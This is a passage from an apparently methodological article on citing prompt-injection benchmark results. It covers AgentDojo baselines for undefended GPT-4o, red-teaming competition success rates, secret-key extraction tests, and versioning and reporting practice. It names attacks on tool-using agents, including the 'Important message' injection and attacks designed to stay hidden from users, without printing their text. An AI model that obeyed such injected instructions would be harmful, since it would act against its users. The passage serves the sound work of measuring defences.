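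The rate of one in 25 doesn't follow from either set of numbers. The rate for 60,000 successes in 2 million chats is one in 33, and the paper's figures give one in 29. This is probably a slip or a loose approximation, although a different definition of a chat could also explain it. The difference hardly matters in a talk, but a news article that quoted the talk would give readers a figure they could not find in the paper.

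A further mistake would be to treat two competitions as one. Gray Swan later ran the three-week contest with 464 participants that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, and its own account gives attack success rates of 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model. Those rates count successes per attempt, so comparing them with the "near 100%" reported for the first competition does not show that agents became far more secure. Measured per attempt, the overall success rate was 3.4% in the first competition and 3.2% (8,648 out of 272,000) in the second.

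It would be just as wrong to conclude from those two rates that security had not improved. The contests used different models, the first included direct attacks, and most scenarios in the second required the attack to stay hidden from the user. Even the total number of successes is hard to interpret without knowing how long the contest lasted. Gray Swan found that participants in the second contest kept breaking models at a roughly constant rate until the end, so a longer contest would probably have produced more successes.

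### The undefended GPT-4o agent

Researchers who need a result for the undefended agent can run it themselves or copy someone else's figure. People copied figures for GPT-4o even though Debenedetti and colleagues estimated that a full AgentDojo run cost less than US$40 in 2024.

The table lists attack success rates for GPT-4o without a defence. Inspect's "Important Instructions" is almost certainly the attack that the AgentDojo paper calls "Important message".

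| Where the figure appears | Model snapshot | Attack | Benchmark | Attack success rate | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo paper, first version | May 2024 | Important message | 629 cases | 53.10% | Own run |
| Debenedetti and colleagues, current table of models | May 2024 | Important message | 629 cases | 47.69% | Own run |
| The same paper, current table of defences | May 2024 | Important message | 629 cases | 57.69% | Probable misprint of 47.69% |
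| Inspect page, "Original Paper Results" | May 2024 | Important Instructions | Apparently 629 cases | 47.69% | Copied from the leaderboard |
| Inspect page, own results | May 2024 | Important Instructions | Version 1.2.1, 944 cases | 31.4% | Re-run |
| *Indirect Prompt Injections*, main comparison | May 2024 | Important message | 629 cases | 57.69% | Copied, with the misprint |
| *Indirect Prompt Injections*, detailed results | August 2024 | Apparently a different wording | 949 cases, plain average of environments | 34.22% | Re-run |

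The DRIFT paper reports 51.7% for the undefended agent. This matches none of the figures in the table, so DRIFT's developers presumably ran that agent themselves.

Only the 57.69% figure is strictly an error. The 53.10% figure is outdated, and the rest are probably correct results of different tests. Choosing the right one among them requires knowing which test the defended agent was tested on.

The choice has a large effect on how good a defence looks. In the detailed results of *Indirect Prompt Injections*, delimiters around the tools' output lowered attack success to 18.99%. Depending on the figure for the undefended agent, that is a reduction of:

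- 45% from the paper's own re-run (34.22%)
- 60% from the AgentDojo paper's table of models (47.69%)
- 67% from the misprint (57.69%)

Only the first comparison is a result of the experiment. In the other two, any effect of the newer snapshot, the different mix of cases or the wording of the attack is attributed to the delimiters.

Copied utility figures can hide how much a defence reduces utility in the same way. On the repaired benchmark in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, the Sanitizer cut benign utility from 82% to roughly 67%. Compared with the 69% in the AgentDojo paper, the drop would seem to be only 2 points.

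Evertz and colleagues provide separate evidence that the May and August snapshots of GPT-4o are not interchangeable. They told each model to protect a secret key, then made about 1,000 attempts to extract it using 16 kinds of attack. The May snapshot revealed the key in 1.01% of attempts (about ten times) and the August snapshot in 0.10% (about once). Chance would rarely produce such a gap if the two were equally resistant. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate was 4.63% with one snapshot and 16.11% with the next. These results can't be used to adjust an AgentDojo score, because the attacks targeted a chatbot rather than an agent with tools, but they do show that "GPT-4o" is too vague a label for a baseline.

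Copying scores is acceptable if the researchers disclose what differs. To show that AgentDojo's tasks are difficult, Debenedetti and colleagues compare models' AgentDojo scores with scores copied from Berkeley's tool-calling leaderboard. They disclose in a footnote that they gave Llama 3 70B a different prompt from the one used for its Berkeley score. Readers can discount the comparison for Llama and keep the others. Without the footnote, they would have attributed the whole difference between Llama's two scores to the tasks.

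### How often papers omit the details

A careful author can repeat a condition only if the original paper states it. The survey by Evertz and colleagues suggests that many papers don't. It covers all 72 papers about LLMs and security that they found at eight leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Fifteen researchers checked these papers for nine common faults. Each paper had two reviewers, who judged it independently and then settled their disagreements.

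Every paper had at least one fault. The most common was giving too little detail to identify the models used, which occurred throughout 53 papers (73.6%) and in parts of another nine. None of the 62 listed this as a limitation. In 34 papers (47.2%), the authors extended findings from particular models to others without sufficient tests. Readers may do the same when a secondary report gives a defence's score without naming the model.

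The survey also includes an attempt to repeat a published method for detecting hate speech. The original paper named the model only as GPT-4, so Evertz and colleagues tried several versions that the name could refer to. The method found 82% of the hateful posts with the June 2023 snapshot and 41% with a January 2024 preview.

For open-weight models, the missing detail may be how much the weights were compressed. Leong's small check found no effect from compression, but Evertz and colleagues found a large one in their secret-key test. CodeLlama 7B revealed the key in 19.39% of attempts with uncompressed weights and 63.27% with 8-bit weights from the same distributor. With 8-bit weights from another distributor, the rate was 14.29%. The paper reports about 1,000 attempts for each configuration, but the first distributor's figures for this model all match counts out of 98. Even with so few attempts,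 chance could not plausibly explain the difference.

Anyone who cites the survey also has to choose between conflicting figures. It gives the share of papers with data leakage, where a model may have seen the test material in training, as 65.2% in one place and 57% in another. The detailed counts add up to 47 of 72 papers, which supports the higher figure. The survey also reports unchecked LLM labels in "15.3% (8)" of the papers, but 8 out of 72 is 11.1%. The percentage is probably wrong, because the rest of that paragraph fits a count of eight.

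The survey can't show how often researchers misquote scores for prompt-injection defences. Only 24 of its papers are about the security of LLMs themselves, it has no separate results for injection defences, and its sample ends before most of the defences in current comparison tables appeared. None of the nine faults it looks for concerns the accuracy of figures that a paper takes from other work. Measuring how often scores are misquoted would require checking a sample of restated scores against the versions of the sources they were taken from.

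## How to cite a figure that may change

A citation for a defence's score should identify the table the number came from and describe the test in enough detail for the reader to judge whether another number is comparable. An author and a year often don't provide enough information for either purpose.

### What identifies a score

Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 272 studies of prompt security, treat every result as depending jointly on five things: the target model, the attack, the defence, the sample of test prompts and the judge that scores the outputs. They study jailbreaks, but the list works for prompt injection too. A citation also needs versions and dates, because years later the authors may have revised the paper and the provider may have changed the model.

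The table applies a longer list to one result from the AgentDojo paper, the attack success rate against GPT-4o without a defence. The last two columns mark the minimum items to include in a sentence in running text and in a table comparing several defences.

| What to record | Example | In a sentence | In a comparison table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who measured it | Debenedetti and colleagues | Always | Always |
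| Paper version, date and table | November 2024 version, table of models | Version or date | All three |
| Metric | Attack success rate | Always | Always, with the definition if papers differ |
| Model snapshot | GPT-4o, May 2024 | Always | Always |
| Run date | 2024 | If the model has no fixed snapshot | Always for hosted models |
| Defence and its code | None | Name, or "no defence" | Name and exact release |
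| Benchmark version and harness | Original release, AgentDojo's own package | Benchmark, and version if there are several | Both |
| Attack and number of attempts | "Important message", one attempt | Attack, and attempts if more than one | Both |
| Number of cases and interval | 629 cases, 43.8% to 51.6% | Number of cases | Both, with the kind of interval |

A sentence about a defence also needs the undefended agent's result from the same test. Most of the required information fits into one sentence, and the rest can go in the reference or a note. A comparison table needs more detail because its rows usually come from different tests. If all the rows share a condition, the caption can give it once.

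The most exact label for code is the commit hash, an identifier for one saved state of a program. A release number is nearly as good if the researchers ran the release unchanged.

The number of cases scored can be far smaller than the advertised size of the benchmark. The SecBench paper reports 47,910 questions, but the developers released only 3,000. Berriche and colleagues, who audited SecBench among other cybersecurity tests, scored only the 661 released questions that are in English, so their "SecBench" score covers 1.4% of the reported benchmark.

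The score also depends on which runs stay in the denominator. Suppose a provider's service rejects 40 out of 100 attacked runs, and the attack succeeds in 6 of the other 60. The attack success rate is 6% if the rejected runs count as failed attacks and 10% if the researchers leave them out. Berriche and colleagues found faults in the denominator in three of the eight cybersecurity benchmarks, and the largest fault changed a score by 99.8 percentage points.

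An interval needs a label naming its method, because different methods give different intervals for the same result and "±" alone doesn't show which one was used. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. Those limits match the Wilson method, while the standard formula gives 76% to 90%. NIST, the US standards institute, tested a third approach, generalized linear mixed models, on results from 22 AI models. In many cases, this approach measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

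### A worked example

The following sentence looks properly sourced:

> According to the 2024 AgentDojo paper, GPT-4o falls for 57.69% of prompt injections.

The number appears in the current version of the paper, but it is almost certainly a misprint for 47.69%. The first version gives 53.10%. The present tense makes a 2024 test of one snapshot sound like a lasting property of every model called GPT-4o. "Prompt injections" is too broad, because the figure covers a single attack, and the sentence omits that the agent had no defence.

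The right replacement depends on the claim. A historical claim is about what researchers reported at a certain time, so it should keep the old number and mention the revision:

> In June 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues reported that their "Important message" attack succeeded against undefended GPT-4o in 53.10% of AgentDojo's 629 security cases. In November they revised the figure to 47.69%.

For a current claim, the writer wants the best available figure for the experiment:

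> In the November 2024 version of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues report that the "Important message" attack succeeded in 47.69% of AgentDojo cases (300 of 629) against the May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o with no defence.

A note should add that another table in the same version has 57.69%, or readers who find that table first will think the citation is wrong. "Current" here refers only to the published record. The figure can't support a claim about how easily attackers can hijack agents in 2026, which would require testing a model in use that year.

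A comparison should take both numbers from the same version and the same test:

> In the November 2024 version, the attack succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.69% of 629 cases without a defence and in 41.65% with delimiters around the tools' output.

The difference is 38 cases, or 6.0 percentage points. If the two rates came from unrelated samples of independent cases, the 95% margin of error would be 5.5 points, so the evidence that delimiters helped is fairly weak. That is why the sentence gives the two rates without the claim that delimiters "cut" attack success.

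Sometimes the numbers have to come from different tests. The sentence should then state how the tests differ:

> Attacks on the May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o succeeded in 47.69% of AgentDojo's original 629 cases, and in 31.4% of 944 cases in a June 2025 run with different software and a later version of the benchmark.

### Rules for common situations

If the paper has a newer version, the writer should find the same table in it. If the number is unchanged, it is better to cite the newer version. If the number has changed, the new one should replace the old one, except in a claim about the past. The argument may have to change too. For example, someone who cited the first version of the AgentDojo paper to claim that correct names strengthen an attack can't just swap in the new percentages, because the effect in the revised version is smaller and could be due to chance.

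*The preprint and the proceedings disagree.* The number in the proceedings may be wrong despite peer review, since the authors may have found an error after the conference and corrected only the preprint. The first step is to look for an explanation from the authors. If there isn't one, the writer can check whether each percentage matches a whole number of cases. One that doesn't is probably wrong. If both numbers are possible, the writer can ask the authors, or cite the proceedings and give the preprint's number in a note. Citing the preprint and putting the proceedings' number in the note would be reasonable if the preprint is clearly later and its other corrections are sound.

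When only a secondary report can be found, that report is the source, and the citation should name it and the date on which the writer read it. For example, Wizwand's page lists an attack success rate of 2.2% for Progent with GPT-4o. A writer who hasn't found that number in the paper on Progent should cite Wizwand for it, not the paper. The number also doesn't belong in a comparison table until someone finds out which attack and benchmark version produced it.

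*The provider has retired the model.* The score is still evidence of what happened in the test, so the writer can cite it in the past tense, with the model snapshot and the date. The writer should also state that nobody can run the test again. The score is a poor baseline for a new defence, which will have to run on another model.

The best way to compare two papers' scores is to run both defences, and the undefended agent, in one set-up. If the rival defence's code isn't available, rerunning the undefended agent still shows how much of the gap comes from the set-up. If that is also impossible, the writer should compare the two papers on every field in the list and state each mismatch.

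Comparing each defence with its own baseline helps less than one might hope, as these made-up results show:

| | Without defence | With defence | Share of attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A | 40% | 10% | 75% |
| Paper B | 8% | 4% | 50% |

Defence B has the lower attack success rate, but defence A prevented a larger share of the attacks. Paper B may have used a model that already resisted the easy attacks, leaving only hard ones for the defence to stop. The two defences can't be ranked from either column.

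### METR's correction of its time horizons

Citing a revised figure is much easier when its authors announce the revision. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, does this for its "time horizons". A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes on half its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths.

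In March 2026, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* explained a mistake in the regularization of this curve. Regularization keeps a fitted model from following random variation in the data too closely. Fixing the mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. The error was in the analysis, so METR presumably didn't have to retest any models.

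An uncorrected figure can be up to 25% higher than the corrected one. If a recent model had a horizon of five hours before the fix, its corrected horizon is probably between four and five hours.

For a single model, the correction is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the upper limit of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the estimate. But the correction lowers the estimates for recent models more than those for older ones, so it also affects the trend. If a series of horizons shows six doublings in 24 months, for example, the doubling time is four months. Lowering the last value by 20% and leaving the first unchanged reduces the number of doublings by log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32, to 5.68, which raises the doubling time to 4.2 months. A writer who cites a growth rate therefore has to check for corrections to the underlying figures,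 even if the rate came from a separate document.

METR also keeps its superseded results available. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that METR updates with new measurements, offers the original calculations from March 2025 as version 1.0 next to the current version 1.1, along with the analysis code and raw data. METR reports that the method stayed the same between the two versions, but that the number of tasks rose from 170 to 228, and the number that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31.

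The regularization fix, however, apparently has no version number. "Time Horizon 1.1" can refer to a value from before or after the fix, so a citation also needs a date. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already lists a modelling error correction, presumably the same one, but the detailed explanation is dated 20 March, so anyone quoting a figure from those weeks should check it against the current data.

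### Pinning a version or citing the latest

Writers who cite a preprint can cite a numbered version or use a link that always opens the newest one. arXiv makes both easy, as its help page *Submission Version Availability* explains.

Pinning the version lets readers check the citation, because they see the table the writer saw even if the authors have since replaced it. A link without a version number can lead to something quite different. When authors split a long paper, arXiv's practice is to replace it with one of the shorter papers and post the others separately, so a table may move to a paper with another identifier. When authors withdraw a paper, the newest version contains only the reason for the withdrawal. The old versions remain available in both cases, but readers have to know which one to open.

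The drawback of pinning is that the citation keeps pointing to any errors in that version. A citation pinned to the AgentDojo paper's first version will always lead to a benign utility of 73.13% for the repeated request, which a later version raised to 85.53%. Readers can see on the paper's page that a newer version exists, but many won't look. Later papers may then copy the old number from the citing paper.

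Always citing the latest version keeps readers from being sent to outdated tables, but a sentence that was accurate when written can then contradict the table it links to, as happened with the 53.10% figure from June 2024. The writer's conclusion may also depend on a result that the latest version no longer contains.

Pinning a citation to a specific version is the better default, because readers then know which version the figure came from and can still look up the newest one. But pinning is safe only if the writer checks for a newer version shortly before publication and, if there is one, updates both the figure and the pin. The reference can record this with a note such as "version 1, June 2024; revised November 2024". It makes sense to repeat the check for each edition of a regularly updated survey.

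Leaderboards and trackers often have no numbered versions to cite. The writer can give the date they read the page and save a copy of it, or cite the underlying data file if the maintainers publish a dated one.

### Guidance on reporting results

Existing guidance covers most of the fields in the table above, but mainly for reporting new results. Much less of it covers what to do when a result changes.

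The arXiv help page on versions covers only documents. It explains how to cite a particular version and invites authors to describe the differences between versions in a comments field, but doesn't require them to. According to the page, the title and author list can also differ between versions, as the AgentDojo paper's title does.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives the most detailed advice on recording a test. The network, which connects government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to number the versions of their tests, keep complete logs, and record the model version, the provider, the commit hash and all settings. The document does not cover attacks on safeguards, the interpretation of results or tests of agents, so prompt-injection tests fall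 outside its scope, although the network notes that many of its practices also apply to agents.

Two of the network's recommendations affect how others should cite the results. As a rule of thumb, it suggests that evaluators use 70% to 80% of a benchmark to adjust their set-up and only the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. This guards against overfitting, but it would leave only 126 to 189 of the original AgentDojo's 629 cases for the final score, and a citation that named only the benchmark would not show this. The network also recommends comparing early results with published scores to detect a badly configured model, and suggests doing so on an exploratory set, which may contain just two to five items. With five items, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 44 percentage points, so the check would detect only a very large drop in the score.

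ISED's list of minimum disclosures is shorter and covers a wider range of tests. It consists of the purpose, the method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty and limitations, and any conflicts of interest. Conflicts of interest are a good reason to include "who measured it" in a citation, because developers have an interest in the outcome whether they test their own defence or a rival's. ISED has no advice on correcting a published result.

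The version of the US guidance that NIST published in January 2026, AI 800-2, is a draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announces the draft and describes its three parts: choosing a benchmark, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Unlike the international document, the draft covers agents and the analysis of results. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), it recommends that evaluators consider publishing results for individual test items as well as totals, and treats the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. Readers need results for individual items to make a paired comparison or apply different weights.

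The comment, which draws on an analysis of over 500 benchmark runs of 14 models, recommends that NIST go further and ask evaluators to run every task several times and report how much the outcome varies on each one. Two agents can have the same average score even if one always fails the same tasks and the other fails different tasks each time, but only the first has weaknesses that its operator can identify and avoid.

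*Every Eval Ever* (2026) presents a shared format for evaluation results and a public database that anyone can contribute to. It responds to two problems. Results are scattered across papers, leaderboards and logs in incompatible formats, and different software gives different scores for nominally the same test.

One record in the EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever Datastore*, for example, lists the model as grok-2-1212, the evaluator as Arcadia Impact (a third party), and the harness as Inspect version 0.3.87. The benchmark is GAIA, the metric is accuracy, and the score is 0.038461538461538464. The unrounded score shows that the result was 1 out of 26 or an equal fraction such as 2 out of 52, which a rounded 3.8% would not show.

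The format also helps with secondary reports. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how contributors can make a score appear on a model's page at Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, with a link back to the full record. Readers who see the score there can then find the test conditions without searching for the original paper.

A reporting format only helps if people fill it in. In the EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards*, a collection of reported results, 78% of the results lacked at least one detail of the set-up. The most common omissions were the limit on output length (77%) and the settings that control how the model chooses words (76%). A record of a prompt-injection result would also have to identify the attack, the defence and the number of attempts.

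Software references can be just as incomplete. The catalogue entry for AgentDojo-Inspect, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's copy of the benchmark, has a permanent identifier and separate dates for first publication and last modification. But its reference to the original software gives only a name, a year and a web address, so it could refer to any of that year's releases.

### What authors and maintainers can do

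Authors can help most by writing a change note. It should give the old and new values of every headline number, the reason for the change, and any conclusion that no longer holds. It should also state whether the authors reran the agents or only rescored the old outputs, because new runs bring new random variation. Two or three sentences are often enough. If the AgentDojo results changed because of a benchmark correction, a note could have read "We replaced the results under attack after correcting the benchmark", and readers would not have to infer the reason from patterns in the tables.

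On arXiv, a short note fits naturally in the comments field, with the details in an appendix. For a web page, a dated list of changes works well. A date alone is not much help. For example, NIST's announcement of its draft has an "updated" date of 10 February 2026 but no note of what changed.

Benchmark maintainers should be careful with version numbers, which may not show how much an edit affects scores. In the scheme that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends, the first number changes with a major redesign, the second with additions or adjustments, and the third with bug fixes. Adding eight injection tasks to Workspace would change the second number, although it increased AgentDojo from 629 to 949 cases. A bug fix would change only the third, but repairs to AgentDojo's tasks and checks raised GPT-4o's utility under attack by 11 points in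 one audit.

Maintainers can measure how a new benchmark version affects scores by running two or three reference models on both versions and publishing the results side by side. Open-weight models are the best choice because they will still be available for the next comparison. Keeping the old version working also lets others test a new defence on the same cases as an old one. The harness can write the benchmark version, model identifier, date and commit hash into every result file so that researchers don't have to remember them.

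Superseded tables should stay online with a clear label and a link to the replacement. Deleting them makes accurate old citations look false. Without a label, readers who find the old tables first through a search engine may mistake them for current results.

Released logs let other people resolve questions that a change note leaves open. They should cover every case, including runs that ended in an error, and show the agent's tool calls as well as the final verdict. Berriche and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers also publish a working reference program for the scoring and report how many responses were invalid. Anyone could then recalculate the published score and check whether a difference comes from the agents or from the scoring.

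Prompt-injection logs contain attacks, and ISED advises evaluators to withhold details that would help malicious users. It suggests sharing sensitive material with developers and trusted institutions and giving the public a general description. A compromise is to publish each case's outcome under a fixed case number, with the attack's name, its version and a checksum of its text. Readers could then confirm that two papers used the same attack, and make a paired comparison of two defences, without seeing the attack.
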